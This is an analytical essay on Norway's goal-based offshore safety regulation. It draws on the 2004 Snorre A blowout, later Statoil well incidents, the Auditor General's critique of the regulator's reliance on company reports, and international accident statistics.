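According to Equinor's *Still working on unstable Snorre well* (2004), the company announced at 22:20 that the well was under control and no gas was reaching the platform, but admitted that gas was rising from the seabed. The well was not in fact under control until twelve hours later. At 22:45 the platform manager, Dag Lygre, and his colleagues decided to restart the main generators while gas was still rising around them. Wackers and Coeckelbergh list this among several breaches of the safety rules during the rescue. The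 restart could have caused a spark, or a complete blackout that would have forced everyone to leave.

Company rules also supported evacuating everybody at this stage, and so did both of Statoil's crisis teams onshore. Lygre asked people with the necessary skills to volunteer to stay. Many were thinking of Piper Alpha. He told them, though nobody had time to check, that unconfined gas would burn off with a dull pop, as on a gas stove, and that fire ships could hold back any flames on the sea long enough for them to escape.

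Another 40 people left at 01:25. Lindberg counts 33 men and two women still on board, which agrees with SINTEF's evacuation figures. Equinor's statement the next morning, *Combating Snorre gas leak* (2004), gives 180 evacuated and 36 remaining.

The crew tried to force the gas back into the reservoir by pumping mud into the well at high pressure, a technique called bullheading. Several attempts with oil-based mud failed and used up the stock, and supply ships could not come near because of the gas. The technician in charge of mixing mud had left on a helicopter by mistake and gave advice by phone from another platform. The pumps and ventilation drew air from under the platform, where the gas was, so the crew rearranged the intakes to draw it from the top.

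From four in the morning they mixed a last batch of 160 cubic metres from water and the minerals barite and bentonite. The earlier mud had a density of 1.45 grams per cubic centimetre, and the new batch had 1.8. At the foot of a column 1,000 metres high, the two muds exert pressures of

1,450 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 1,000 m ≈ 142 bar

1,800 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 1,000 m ≈ 177 bar

The crew would have needed nearly 2,300 metres of the lighter mud to balance the reservoir's maximum pressure of 325 bar by weight alone, but only about 1,840 metres of the heavier mud. The difference mattered because the well was leaking, so they could not be sure of filling the whole column.

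They started pumping at about a quarter past nine, when the gauges showed 156 bar in the pipe and 72 bar in the space around it. At 10:22 both gauges showed zero, so the weight of the mud alone was holding the gas down. The tanks were almost empty, with too little mud left for another attempt. An hour later, Equinor's *Gas leak probably stopped* (2004) reported that gas no longer appeared on the surface.

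Statoil later estimated that gas had escaped at 20 to 30 kilograms a second. The gas had dug large craters in the seabed, one of them at an anchor for the platform's tethers. If the tethers at one corner had failed, the platform could have capsized and sunk onto the 42 wellheads below, and oil might have flowed from many wells at once. PSA concluded that "only chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented a major accident.

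Wackers and Coeckelbergh conclude that resilience lies in people more than in procedures. The blowout gives this view a good deal of support. The crew knew the platform in detail, partly because it was so worn that they were constantly repairing it, and they saw that an emergency procedure meant to keep them safe was stopping them from closing the well. But the wind helped disperse the gas, and no spark reached it. If the gas had ignited with 35 people still on board, investigators would probably have judged the same decisions very differently.

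### What the investigators found

The PSA recorded 28 nonconformities. Lindberg reports that 21 arose onshore during planning and seven on the platform, and that the earliest occurred more than a year before the blowout. SINTEF cautions against reading these breaches of the regulations as 28 causes. Two, for example, were a slow headcount and poor record-keeping during the emergency.

PSA grouped the most serious failings under four headings: staff did not follow the company's governing documents, they did not understand or carry out risk assessments properly, managers were not involved enough, and the well lacked the barriers that the regulations required. PSA's director, Magne Ognedal, said that he had very rarely seen so much go wrong at once, according to the agency's annual report (Petroleumstilsynet, *Årsberetning 2004*).

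Many of the breaches were failures of the checks themselves, so they are especially relevant to internal control. Statoil's internal audit method could not reveal that people were ignoring the governing documents. Its approval routines were deficient, and its technical experts did not assess the combined risk. Someone removed mentions of risks from the detailed programme, and the studies of possible hazards never reached the crew who carried out the work. The crew did not stop the operation before perforating the pipe. PSA thought that working checks would have caught every nonconformity, and asked why Statoil had not noticed earlier that its checks weren't working.

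Statoil's own inquiry was briefer but reached a similar conclusion. Equinor's *Taking action after Snorre inquiry* (2005) names suction as the direct cause and lists inadequate planning, poor appreciation of the risk and failure to follow governing documents as the underlying causes.

Schiefloe and colleagues asked why competent people had behaved like this. According to Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), one of their main conclusions was that managers had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions. IRIS gives more detail. Consultants hoped for new contracts and were slower to criticise than permanent employees. The contractor's workers heard Statoil say that safety came first but were not always sure how people on the platform would react if they pointed out a risk. Managers were short of time and put off tasks that had no firm deadline. Production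 came first when priorities conflicted, and employees expected to deal with problems as they came up.

The sources disagree about one possible explanation. People in Statoil told IRIS that the company had formally excused the Snorre organisation from adopting its management systems for a period after the takeover. IRIS found no document confirming this, and Schiefloe and colleagues wrote that Snorre A had long been using Statoil's systems by the time of the blowout. If Statoil did grant the exemption, it knowingly left a gap in its internal control. The model has a more serious problem if there was no exemption, because the systems were then in place and people did not follow them.

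The public prosecutor fined Statoil 80 million kroner, about 10 million euros according to TerraDaily (2005). Statoil accepted the fine, and no individual was prosecuted. The fine was the largest on a company in Norwegian history at the time, but it equalled only about one day of Statoil's profit after tax. The blowout itself cost far more, as production stopped for over two months and the field's owners had to defer about 4 billion kroner of revenue. Statoil cancelled the review even though the potential losses from a blowout already gave it a strong financial reason to look for the hazard.

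### Had anyone measured the problem beforehand?

Statoil had surveyed the safety culture on Snorre A in 2003. In *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (2009), the Norwegian safety researcher Stian Antonsen compared the answers with the investigations of the blowout and found that the survey had given a much more favourable picture. People who are proud of coping with a worn-out platform may sincerely report that safety is good. Investigators are biased too, because they look for faults after an accident, so the truth may lie between the two accounts. Either way, the survey gave managers no reason to worry about this crew or its planners.

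Surveys have some value. The regulator's annual report notes that, across the Norwegian shelf, employees who were more satisfied with safety tended to work on installations that did better on other measures. But an average tendency across many platforms is a poor guide to how a particular team will handle a particular well.

The usual accident statistics would not have helped much either. The same report records no deaths in 2004 and the lowest number of oil and gas leaks since 1996. Snorre A was still the largest single contributor to that year's rise in the estimated risk of deaths in a major accident.

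### Who knew about each hazard

Hardly anything that went wrong on Snorre A was new to everyone.

| Hazard missing from the plan | Who knew about it | Kind of unanticipated hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, holed casing open to the reservoir | The planning team and some of the crew | Known in the company, but dropped |
| Suction from pulling a tight-fitting pipe | Drillers generally | Known in the industry |
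| A liner that the blowout preventer could not grip or cut | The drilling supervisor | Known to a colleague, who got a wrong answer |
| Damage to the outer casing at 510 metres | Disputed | Perhaps known to nobody |
| Gas rising from the seabed around the platform | Others in the industry | Known elsewhere, missing from emergency plans |

The weak casing is the most important and the hardest to classify. SINTEF notes that the team's discussions show it knew about the holes, and the September decision to keep the reservoir closed shows it understood what they meant. The final programme did not reflect this knowledge. Records had been lost, and the planners never spoke to the people who had been there in 1995, but these problems alone don't explain the omission. A company can lose track of a hazard it has already found by changing the plan that dealt with it.

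The damage to the outer casing is the best candidate for a hazard that nobody knew about. Wackers and Coeckelbergh call it unknown. But according to IRIS, people learned in 2004 that both casings had holes, and nobody considered the danger of the outer one failing.

Statoil had trained its crew for a blowout on the drilling deck and had not expected one through the seabed, let alone both at once. Its engineers had put the air intakes under the platform to keep the rain out. Yet the regulator's annual report describes how, on 20 August, only three months before the blowout, a gas pipeline from the Jotun A installation ruptured and sent gas to the surface with great force. How such gas behaves was probably less well understood than the fact that a leak could happen. Tveit's *Risiko knyttet til gassutslipp under vann* reports that in 2006 the regulator ran a project on how gas from an underwater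 leak moves through the sea and spreads in the air above it.

### Would a fixed rule have caught it?

Norwegian regulations already required two independent, tested barriers, and a revised version of D-010 had come out in August 2004. Statoil's method did not meet the requirement, so restating the rule would not have helped.

A narrower rule might have done better, such as one that forbids a crew to open a reservoir until the second barrier has passed a test at the reservoir's full pressure. In P-31A, the reservoir could reach 325 bar, and the casing had failed at 194 bar. Anyone with both numbers could have applied the rule and stopped the job, without needing imagination or a risk analysis. A similar rule could forbid pulling any pipe through a blowout preventer that cannot close on it, unless the crew has tested another barrier first.

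But a rule can draw attention away from the larger danger. According to Wackers and Coeckelbergh, the reservoir specialists asked for the cement partly to comply with D-010, which requires a barrier against flow between zones. The change they proposed followed one part of the standard but led their colleagues to break a more important part.

Even a good rule depends on who answers the questions it raises. Five days before the blowout, a requirement prompted a careful supervisor to send an e-mail asking about it. The question then went to the engineer who had written the programme, and one mistaken reply ended the matter. Somebody outside the project might have made the same mistake, but would have had less reason to want the answer to be no.

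### A regulator's permit or an outside challenger

The American system would have required Statoil to get permission for a significant change to the plan. In Norway, a change to one well's programme would not normally have reached the regulator, PSA. Work started seventeen days after the planning meeting of 2 November, which would have given an engineer at PSA enough time to read a few pages.

The content of those pages would have mattered more than the time. The final programme did not reflect the well's poor condition, so a reviewer who read only that document would have seen a routine job. To find out otherwise, the reviewer would have had to ask for the old pressure tests. Speed is also a risk. At Macondo, the American regulator approved one of BP's late changes on the day BP applied.

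The inquiry into Australia's Montara blowout proposed a more promising version, which SINTEF quotes. Companies should have to tell the regulator whenever they intend to remove a barrier, even if they think the well will still be safe. This rule would have suited Snorre A. The planners did not see that the change was dangerous, so a duty to report dangerous changes would not have helped, but they must have known that they were about to make holes in a plugged pipe.

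The cancelled review was the closest thing to an outside challenge. Wackers and Coeckelbergh doubt that it would have prevented the blowout, because they think the people involved could not imagine how the separate steps would combine. This seems too pessimistic, since the team had made the right decision in September and some of its members disagreed with the later change. An outsider would only have needed to ask why the team had wanted to keep the reservoir closed and what had improved since then.

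The visitor would also have needed the power to make Statoil act on the answer. The reviewers were busy colleagues from elsewhere in the company, and the project could postpone their visit and, in the end, go ahead without them. An independent well examiner is harder to avoid in Britain, because the law requires the operator to consult one. On Snorre A, managers signed the programme four days before the review was due. Even if the reviewers had come and spotted the problem at once, they would have had to ask Statoil to withdraw its approval when the rig was already over the well.

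## Repeat incidents and a regulator that trusted company reports

After the Snorre A blowout, PSA ordered Statoil to find out why its staff had broken so many rules. Internal control depends on the company then learning enough to prevent a similar accident, and on the regulator noticing if it doesn't. Two later well incidents tested whether the company had learned enough. In a critical report on PSA, the Office of the Auditor General (2019), which audits the Norwegian state for parliament, examined whether the regulator was noticing such failures.

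### Gullfaks C: many risk assessments, one shared barrier

On 19 May 2010 the crew of Gullfaks C, a Statoil platform in the North Sea, lost control of a well. They were using managed pressure drilling, a method for wells with a narrow gap between pore pressure and fracture pressure. A hole opened in the casing and mud escaped through it. The casing was part of both the primary and the secondary barrier, so the hole damaged both.

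PSA audited the planning of the well and found that Statoil had planned for two years and carried out many risk assessments, but that the methods did not suit such a complex operation and the planners had missed important risks. The planners had little experience with managed pressure drilling or the Gullfaks field, and they brought in the company's own experts on that drilling method only late in the process. Statoil's investigators added that someone had changed the drilling programme without documentation or formal approval. The Snorre A team had cancelled its risk review, so an obvious remedy was to hold more reviews, but the Gullfaks planners missed important risks despite holding many.

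In December 2010, PSA ordered Statoil to carry out an independent assessment of why the measures it took after earlier incidents, including Snorre A, had not worked on Gullfaks.

### Why the lessons of 2004 did not last

Statoil commissioned the IRIS study as part of its response. The researchers interviewed employees at several levels of Statoil and its contractors, studied documents, and surveyed Statoil's drilling and well staff and nine contractor companies. They had very little time and worked with a Statoil project group, but they wrote that nobody there had challenged their independence. Their 2011 conclusions were critical enough to make that believable.

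IRIS found that several of the measures taken after Snorre A were good individually. They covered important subjects and helped correct the nonconformities that PSA had listed. But some conflicted with others. Statoil tried to improve planning and risk assessment by writing more detailed work processes, while also trying to simplify its documents and reduce bureaucracy. It also underestimated how long such changes take.

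Then, in 2007, Statoil merged with the oil and gas division of Norsk Hydro, gave every employee a new position, and copied many of its own procedures into Hydro's system. The combined system was supposed to be simpler, but employees found it harder to use, and it sometimes contained contradictory requirements for the same operation. Much of the management team at Gullfaks C also changed between autumn 2009 and spring 2010, and the departing managers passed on too little of what they knew. Snorre A had lost knowledge in a similar way when it changed operators.

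Some of the barriers to learning came from how Statoil responded to accidents. Investigators often had too little time, and the company seemed more concerned with closing PSA's orders than with learning. Employees were nervous about new incidents and orders, so they produced too many measures, too quickly and with too little thought. The company often failed to follow up on these measures, and people grew tired of them.

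Other barriers concerned power and criticism. Informal networks could obstruct changes the formal organisation was trying to make. On Gullfaks C, people felt that managers had dealt poorly with criticism of the operation, and Statoil had no proper system for handling such concerns. Senior managers had great faith in the company's management system and tended to blame errors on employees misusing it, so they seldom asked whether the system itself was at fault. IRIS considered these problems the most fundamental. It recommended a simpler management system and a clear policy of encouraging dissent, with a formal process for handling it.

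The interviews call for some caution, because people who explain an accident afterwards may find it convenient to blame procedures and managers. But the finding about orders matters for judging the regulator, because it suggests that pressure from PSA helped produce hasty measures. PSA closed its Gullfaks order in July 2012, after meetings in which Statoil presented its improvements. In 2015, PSA again found serious deficiencies in drilling and well operations on Gullfaks C, including poor control over the condition of safety-critical equipment.

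### Songa Endurance: a plug left out to save twelve hours

In October 2016 the drilling rig Songa Endurance was working for Statoil on the Troll field, west of Bergen. As on Snorre A, the crew was to plug an old well permanently and prepare it for a new branch. PSA's investigation report (2017) details what went wrong.

Statoil's original plan called for a plug deep in the production tubing, the pipe that carries oil up the well. The final programme, approved in July 2016, instead relied on valves already fitted to the tubing, which normally controlled the flow of oil and gas. This would save about 12 hours. Thin hydraulic control lines ran from the valves to the top of the well. Once the crew had removed the equipment there, the upper ends of the lines were exposed, and a pressure of 28 to 138 bar could open or close the valves.

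At 03:00 on 15 October, the crew tested the connection between the blowout preventer and the well at 175 bar, which probably opened the valves. For the next six and a half hours, fluid drained from the well into the porous rock while gas flowed in. At 09:33, as the crew was attaching a tool to the top of the tubing, the pipe shot up six metres. Water and gas rose about 50 metres to the top of the derrick and threw two tonnes of metal parts across the drill floor.

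Nobody was standing in the restricted area where the parts landed. The drillers quickly closed the rubber ring in the blowout preventer, which stopped most of the flow. They also tried to cut the pipe, but the preventer's blades could not cut through the tool that was in the way. Stabilising the well took another 11 days. PSA regarded the incident as one of the most serious on the Norwegian shelf since Snorre A.

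Statoil's guide to plugging wells on Troll already recommended a deep plug in wells of this type and warned that any pressure test would affect the control lines. As on Snorre A, somebody could have caught the problem by comparing two numbers, the test pressure and the pressure that would move the valves. But Statoil held two risk meetings without inviting the suppliers of the valves or the wellhead equipment, and several of its planners did not know this type of well.

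The company's own controls did not stop the change either. Statoil normally required evidence that such a valve would stay closed, or precautions if it might not. It approved an exemption for one of the valves although the project had not met that requirement. The day before the incident, staff offshore also changed the procedure without anyone properly assessing the risk. The crew would now close the rubber ring after attaching the tool instead of before, because the tool was easier to fit with the ring open.

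PSA could not have caught any of this when it gave consent, because the consent covered eight years of the rig's work on Troll and Statoil had described the planned operations as standard. Statoil later acknowledged to the Auditor General's staff that the method used on this well was not standard.

PSA found five nonconformities and said that the incident clearly resembled those on Gullfaks C and Snorre A.

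| | Snorre A, 2004 | Gullfaks C, 2010 | Songa Endurance, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the plan | The crew opened the reservoir early | Someone changed the programme without formal approval | Valves replaced a deep plug |
| Weakness in the barriers | Casing too weak for the reservoir's pressure | Both barriers relied on the same casing | A pressure test could open the valves |
| Missing from the planning | The drilling contractor | Experts on the drilling method, until late | Suppliers of the valves and wellhead |
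| Knowledge the planners did not use | Old pressure tests | Experience from earlier wells | Statoil's warning about pressure tests |

Statoil's investigators partly blamed confirmation bias among the Troll staff. They also pointed to a stronger focus on cost, although Statoil told the Auditor General's staff that cost pressure had not contributed. The rig's owner, Songa Offshore, said that a long run without incidents had made Statoil think drilling on Troll was easy. Songa then began having a third party check operators' drilling plans, which is close to the outside challenge that Snorre A lacked.

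### How much had Statoil really failed to learn?

The Office of the Auditor General found that five serious incidents from 2004 to 2016 had many of the same underlying causes. Two of them were gas leaks, on Gullfaks B in December 2010 and Heimdal in May 2012. PSA replied that these causes are typical of well incidents and that an investigation will always find some fault, often in one of these areas.

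That objection is reasonable, because "insufficient risk analysis" fits almost any accident and the five had very different direct causes. PSA also noted that the great majority of well operations go smoothly and that the trend in well incidents between 2004 and 2017 was favorable. Statoil may have learned a good deal from Snorre A without enough of it reaching the people who planned one unusual well on Troll.

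But Snorre A and Songa Endurance resemble each other in more specific ways. In both cases, a team preparing to reuse an old well dropped a safer plan to save time, overlooked evidence the company already had, and left equipment inside the blowout preventer that the preventer could not cut. The lessons of 2004 should have helped most on this kind of job.

PSA's published order after Songa Endurance required Statoil to explain why its earlier improvements had not had the necessary effect on the Troll drilling organisation. PSA had made similar demands after Gullfaks C and Heimdal. It closed the Heimdal order in May 2013, four months after issuing it, because Statoil reported that its measures had been effective. Between 2013 and 2017, PSA found 22 nonconformities in seven audits of Heimdal, the second-highest average of any production facility.

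This time PSA went back to check, and in September 2017 its auditors visited both the rig and the onshore offices. They found more awareness of well control, but also risk analyses that did not give a complete picture. Statoil had meanwhile cut the number of rigs on Troll from four to three, so each had to drill faster. Before a meeting in March 2018, the company sent PSA a new risk analysis. PSA criticised it for not discussing uncertainty, which had been part of PSA's definition of risk for three years.

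### What the Auditor General examined

The audit mainly covered 2013 to 2017. The Auditor General's staff interviewed PSA, companies, unions and the police, analysed PSA's supervision data, and reviewed 95 cases in which people had reported concerns. They also studied four cases in depth: the Goliat platform, the Songa Endurance incident, and two onshore plants (the Mongstad refinery and the Nyhamna gas plant). The office chose these four for their risk and significance, so they show how supervision can fail in difficult cases but not how often it fails.

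Its main conclusion was that PSA's supervision had a limited effect on safety work in these cases. Companies did not always correct breaches, and some wrongly told PSA in writing that they had. PSA often relied on companies' letters and on meetings without checking the plant. The office was more positive about how PSA followed up incidents and reports of concern, although it found gaps in the records.

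PSA's figures show how rarely it went beyond recording a breach:

| PSA's actions, 2013–2017 | Total |
|---|---|
| Audits and other supervisory activities | 582 |
| Nonconformities found in them | 1,268 |
| Orders | 25 |
| Suspensions of operations | 1 |
| Coercive fines | 0 |
| Reports to the police | 0 |

That is about one order for every 50 nonconformities, and some of the orders followed accidents. PSA had never used coercive fines or administrative penalties. It thought penalties had little effect on companies with such large cash flows. It considered orders very severe in this industry and usually the best way to get improvements.

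PSA did help the police with 28 investigations over the five years. But the public prosecutor said PSA had promised in 2014 to start reporting cases itself, and four years later it had not reported one. Prosecution could be hard even when PSA was involved. After the Heimdal leak, PSA advised the police that the company's breaches could justify a criminal penalty, then withdrew that advice after prosecutors said its information would make a weak case.

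### Goliat: permission on the strength of a plan

Goliat is a floating platform and the first to produce oil in the Barents Sea. The Italian company Eni operated it and owned 65 per cent of the field, and Statoil owned the rest. Eni had never operated a field development in Norway before. A South Korean yard built the platform, which was two years late and about 18 billion kroner over budget when it arrived in 2015.

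The designers enclosed the processing equipment to protect it from the cold. Leaking gas would therefore build up faster than on an open platform, so preventing ignition was especially important. Every year from 2012 to 2015, PSA found deficiencies in how Eni controlled ignition sources, which include electric motors, damaged cables and other equipment that can produce sparks.

In February 2015, on the day the platform left South Korea, Eni applied for consent to start using it. In a statement attached to the application, the safety representatives warned that Eni's systems listed some unfinished jobs as finished, which might make the remaining work look smaller than it was. PSA confirmed this in June, when its auditors found that Eni had marked breaches in lifting and logistics as corrected without correcting them. In September they found nine nonconformities in the electrical systems and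 concluded that Eni did not have an adequate overview of the remaining electrical work.

PSA took almost a year to decide on the application. In December 2015 it asked Eni for documents showing that all the safety systems had been tested and worked. It also took the unusual step of asking Statoil, Eni's partner, to assess whether Goliat was ready. Eni replied on 7 January 2016 with a plan for completing the work. PSA granted consent on 19 January, on condition that Eni carried out the plan and Statoil completed its review.

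Statoil's reviewers reported on 12 February that much work remained and that Eni still lacked a full overview of it. People within Eni disagreed about how much of the work on ignition sources was done. PSA did not ask for the report, because it assumed the two companies would deal with the findings. On 11 March both companies wrote that Goliat was ready, and production began the next day, although PSA had not checked whether Eni had met the conditions.

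Consent was not obviously reckless at the time. Eni, Statoil and the workers' representatives on Goliat all told the Auditor General's staff that it had been appropriate, given what people knew. But PSA knew by then that it could not rely on Eni's records, so a plan to finish the work was poor evidence that Eni would finish it, and a letter from Eni saying it had was not much better.

A gas leak stopped production in April 2016. In August, after a gas alarm, the platform lost power from shore, the emergency generator failed, and Eni evacuated some of the crew. PSA issued orders after that incident, after a serious injury, and over repeated breaches in other areas, but it did not stop production.

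The shutdown came in autumn 2017. By then, workers and others had sent PSA eight reports of concern about the electrical systems, five of them before the consent. Partly because of these reports, PSA carried out an electrical audit in September, while production was already stopped for maintenance, and again found poor control of ignition sources. Another report then warned that Eni planned to restart despite objections from the safety representatives. In October PSA ordered Eni not to resume production until it had surveyed the electric motors and reduced the risk. Inspectors went on board in November to check the work, and production resumed in December.

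The Auditor General described PSA's failure to check before granting consent as "very reprehensible", the third most serious of its four grades of criticism. The audit also gives some direct evidence that physical checks help. Between the early design phase and the start of production, PSA's auditors combined interviews and documents with checks at the yard or on the platform in 11 of 17 audits. They found an average of three nonconformities in those audits and 0.5 in the other six. PSA may have chosen to look more closely where it expected trouble, so the checks probably don't explain the whole difference. But an auditor who reads only Eni's records cannot discover that a job recorded as complete is unfinished.

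### Mongstad: a known problem and an unseen pipe

On 25 October 2016, ten days after the Songa Endurance incident, a worker at Statoil's Mongstad refinery turned a valve on a pipe full of hydrogen-rich gas. The pipe broke where it had rusted under its insulation. Nobody had maintained that part of it since 1983. The gas did not ignite, but Statoil gave the incident its highest severity rating.

Statoil and PSA knew that rust under insulation was a problem at Mongstad, which had a large maintenance backlog and frequent leaks. The rust had already caused a powerful steam leak in 2012. When Statoil wrote to PSA in 2013 about what it had done since that leak, it did not mention that it had cut the maintenance budget in 2010, 2011 and 2012. Statoil's investigators later found that it had made those cuts without first analysing the risk. The company had planned to inspect or maintain, by 2014,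 all the pipes that could rust, but had reached only 45 per cent of them before the 2016 leak.

PSA audited this maintenance in January 2016, nine months before the leak. It reviewed Statoil's systems but did not inspect the pipes, and it found no nonconformities. Statoil's investigators later showed that the company had known more about the problem than it told the auditors. PSA accepts that it should have gone to the plant earlier and made more checks, though it doubts that finding breaches would necessarily have prevented the leak. An inspector could easily have missed that one pipe in such a large refinery, but would have had a better chance of seeing how far behind the maintenance was.

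After the leak, PSA ordered Statoil to make realistic maintenance plans and returned to check on them. In 2017 and 2018 the company carried out or planned three to four times as much of this maintenance as in an average earlier year.

PSA took a similar approach to computer security. In 2014 an IT contractor's employee in India restarted a server at Mongstad while a ship was loading petrol. Statoil's study found that some measures from earlier security incidents had been recorded as complete but not put in place. PSA had this study when it audited the company in 2016, but it relied on meetings and documents, listed no nonconformities, and treated many of the weaknesses as Statoil's responsibility.

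### The replies, and what has changed

Anniken Hauglie, the minister responsible for PSA, replied that the four cases were unusually demanding and did not represent PSA's work as a whole. She defended supervision based on dialogue and trust, arguing that it makes responsibility clear and lets PSA send a stronger signal when trust fails. But she accepted that PSA might need to use its powers more clearly and check more often whether companies had complied. The Auditor General answered that PSA had supervised these facilities more closely than usual. The closer supervision makes the result more worrying, although difficult projects would produce more breaches under any regulator.

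The Office of the Auditor General stressed in its press release that Equinor, called Statoil until 2018, accounted for more than 70 per cent of Norwegian petroleum activity (Riksrevisjonen, 2019). Per-Kristian Foss, the Auditor General, found it worrying that even this company had sometimes failed to act on PSA's findings. The Norwegian parliament's control committee visited Mongstad in April 2019 and then held a public hearing (Stortinget, 2019). Before the hearing, the committee's chairman said he wanted to know how the minister would make sure that companies followed orders (Petro.no, *Vi har hatt for stor tillit til oljeselskapene*).

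The government kept the regime. *Årsrapport 2019*, the annual report of Petroleumstilsynet (PSA), repeats the conclusion of a 2018 white paper that the system worked well and should continue, but with "strong and clear" supervision. Riksrevisjonen, the Office of the Auditor General, says it normally follows up an audit after three years, but it does not appear to have published a follow-up of this one.

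Recent orders suggest that the regulator, now called Havtil, does return to old findings. In 2025 Havtil gave Island Offshore until 1 December to correct breaches it had found earlier. The trade magazine Offshore reported that in January 2026 Havtil issued an order to Macro Offshore, which runs a floating hotel for offshore workers, after an audit found that the company had only partly dealt with earlier nonconformities. Havtil required the company to set deadlines for analysing the risks in its working environment and to document that it had done the work.

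Equinor has also continued to test the regulator's authority. In April 2025 it asked for an exemption to use night work during maintenance on the Troll A platform. Havtil refused, and Equinor did not appeal. In July the company used night work anyway, to repair a leak it found during the maintenance. Havtil's *Order to Equinor Troll A use of night work* (2025) rejects the idea that the repair was separate from the planned maintenance.

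These cases show that the regulator is willing to issue orders over repeated or deliberate breaches, but they are too few to show whether it now checks plants more often. Havtil's *Årsrapport 2024* records a growing backlog of corrective maintenance across the industry. *Årsrapport 2025* describes generally good results over time, but also breaches, serious incidents, and a death during a lifting operation at Mongstad in September 2025.

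### A fault in the goals or in the enforcement?

Much of what the Auditor General found looks like weak enforcement. PSA could have acted on Goliat under the existing regulations, which already set requirements for electrical equipment in areas where gas might explode. PSA had cited those requirements to Eni before granting consent. A more prescriptive regulator that accepted the same letters would have made the same mistake. When PSA finally used its powers and sent inspectors, Eni did the required work within about two months.

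The hazards were also mostly familiar. PSA and the companies knew about the ignition sources on Goliat and the rust at Mongstad. Even a perfect list of hazards would have helped little if the company could mark an item as finished and nobody went to look.

But PSA's reluctance was partly a result of how Norway regulates, and PSA itself linked its sparing use of sanctions to the design of the regime. If the state wants companies to take responsibility, its inspectors have a principled reason not to check everything, which is also convenient when they are busy. Equinor made the same argument when PSA began to follow Mongstad more closely, warning that too much follow-up could blur who was responsible for decisions. The argument has some merit when applied to choosing a maintenance method, but much less when applied to checking whether the company did the maintenance it promised, because an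 inspector can check that work and still leave the decisions to the company.

Goal-based regulation can depend less on trust than Norway's does. Britain also sets goals, but it requires independent verification of critical equipment. Norway could add more physical checks and stronger penalties without returning to the detailed rules of the 1970s, and its Auditor General recommended changes of this kind.

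Stronger enforcement would probably do less to help companies learn. After Snorre A, Statoil paid a record fine and lost far more in production, yet six years later a Gullfaks team still planned a well without the right experts. If IRIS is right that fear of new orders led to hasty measures, heavier penalties could lead to more of them unless the regulator also waits to see whether the measures work. PSA closed the Heimdal order after four months, when Statoil had had time to change its procedures but not to show that people would follow them on the next difficult job.

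## What accident records can show about the two kinds of regulation

Investigators and auditors mostly study operations that went wrong. Norway could have had fewer accidents than countries with more prescriptive rules, even with every failure they found at Statoil. Several organisations publish figures that might show whether it did, and the figures for deaths are much lower in northern Europe.

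### Deaths per hour worked

The best-known comparison is in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the National Commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies worked in both places, so the Commission attributed the gap to culture and regulation rather than to the nature of the business.

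The Commission charted data from three organisations. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* (2011), the chart shows that European waters were five times safer in the drilling contractors' figures, nearly four times safer in the oil producers' figures, and eight times safer in the national regulators' figures, which covered only 2007 to 2009. All three sets of figures show a gap, but its size varies considerably between them.

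The American death rates may be overstated. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) notes that American companies apparently reported their working hours inconsistently or incompletely before 2010, and missing hours inflate a rate of deaths per hour. But if the true rates were equal, companies would have had to leave out three-quarters of their hours to produce a fourfold gap, which seems unlikely.

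Figures for a single country and year are much weaker evidence. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, reports 41.2 million working hours for Norway in 2020. One death would have raised that year's fatality rate from zero to 2.4 per 100 million hours.

Norway does well over longer periods. Vinnem (2023), in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, compared the countries whose regulators share data and found that Norway had by far the lowest death rate among those that reported any deaths between 2010 and 2020. It also had the highest rate of severe injuries, so a ranking by injuries would have put it last. Norwegian companies may report injuries more fully or count more of them as severe, and Vinnem could not establish whether the countries define severe injuries the same way.

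### Losses of well control

Vinnem points out that Norway's recent death rate in practice measures ordinary workplace accidents, because he counts no fatal major accident on an installation since 1985. Well incidents are closer to the hazards that matter here. The American regulator's definition of these incidents, in MMS's *Loss of Well Control*, covers any uncontrolled flow of fluid from a well, underground or at the surface, and any flow through a diverter, which vents gas away from the rig.

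*Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators for Alaska OCS* (Bercha, 2014) calculated how often loss of well control occurred between 1980 and 2011. A well-year is one well in production for one year, and an intervention is later work inside an existing well.

| | US Gulf of Mexico | North Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Wells drilled | 31,574 | 13,727 |
| Losses of control in drilling, per 1,000 wells | 3.45 | 2.99 |
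| Losses in production, per 1,000 well-years | 0.106 | 0.051 |
| Losses in interventions, per 1,000 well-years | 0.314 | 0.355 |

At the American rate, the North Sea would have had about 47 losses of control during drilling instead of about 41, a difference that chance could easily produce. During production, the North Sea's rate of losses of control was half the American rate, but it is based on only about three events. The period also began before Britain had offshore safety cases and while Norway was still replacing its detailed rules, so the North Sea figures mix the two kinds of regulation.

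*SINTEF Offshore Blowout Database* (Holand, 2025) lists 324 blowouts and similar events in the US Gulf since the 1950s, 59 in Britain and 42 in Norway. They killed 91 people in the US Gulf and one in each of the other two countries. These totals don't account for how many wells each country drilled, and 59 of the deaths in the US Gulf happened before 1980. The database covers only wells, so it omits the Alexander L. Kielland and Piper Alpha disasters, which together killed 290 people.

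Kicks are more common than blowouts and so easier to compare. In *Comparison between Kick Occurrences in the Gulf of Mexico and Offshore Norway*, Holand and Kleiner found significantly more kicks per well in the US Gulf than off Norway between 2009 and 2015. They assumed that Norway slightly under-reports kicks and that duplicate entries slightly inflate the American count. They considered the comparison feasible partly because the two countries' regulatory regimes were similar, and they looked for natural as well as human causes of the difference. Their result therefore only weakly supports the view that goal-based regulation prevents kicks.

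### What Norway counts each year

Norway's annual risk survey, RNNP, gives the most detailed picture of any one country. These are the main offshore indicators in the latest edition, from Havtil (2026):

| Indicator | What it counts | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbon leaks | Unignited leaks of oil or gas from processing equipment at more than 0.1 kilograms a second | 5, all in the smallest category |
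| Well control incidents | Incidents during drilling, graded by severity | 15, one of them serious |
| Near misses | Leaks, well incidents, collisions, structural damage and other events that could have become a major accident, excluding helicopters | 32 |
| Total indicator | Near misses weighted by their potential to kill, per hour worked | Slightly lower than in 2024 |
| Barrier tests | The share of routine tests that safety equipment fails | Three kinds of valve did worse than the industry's norm |

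The serious well incident happened on the rig Deepsea Bollsta, where water mixed with gas gushed up through the drill floor during a cutting operation.

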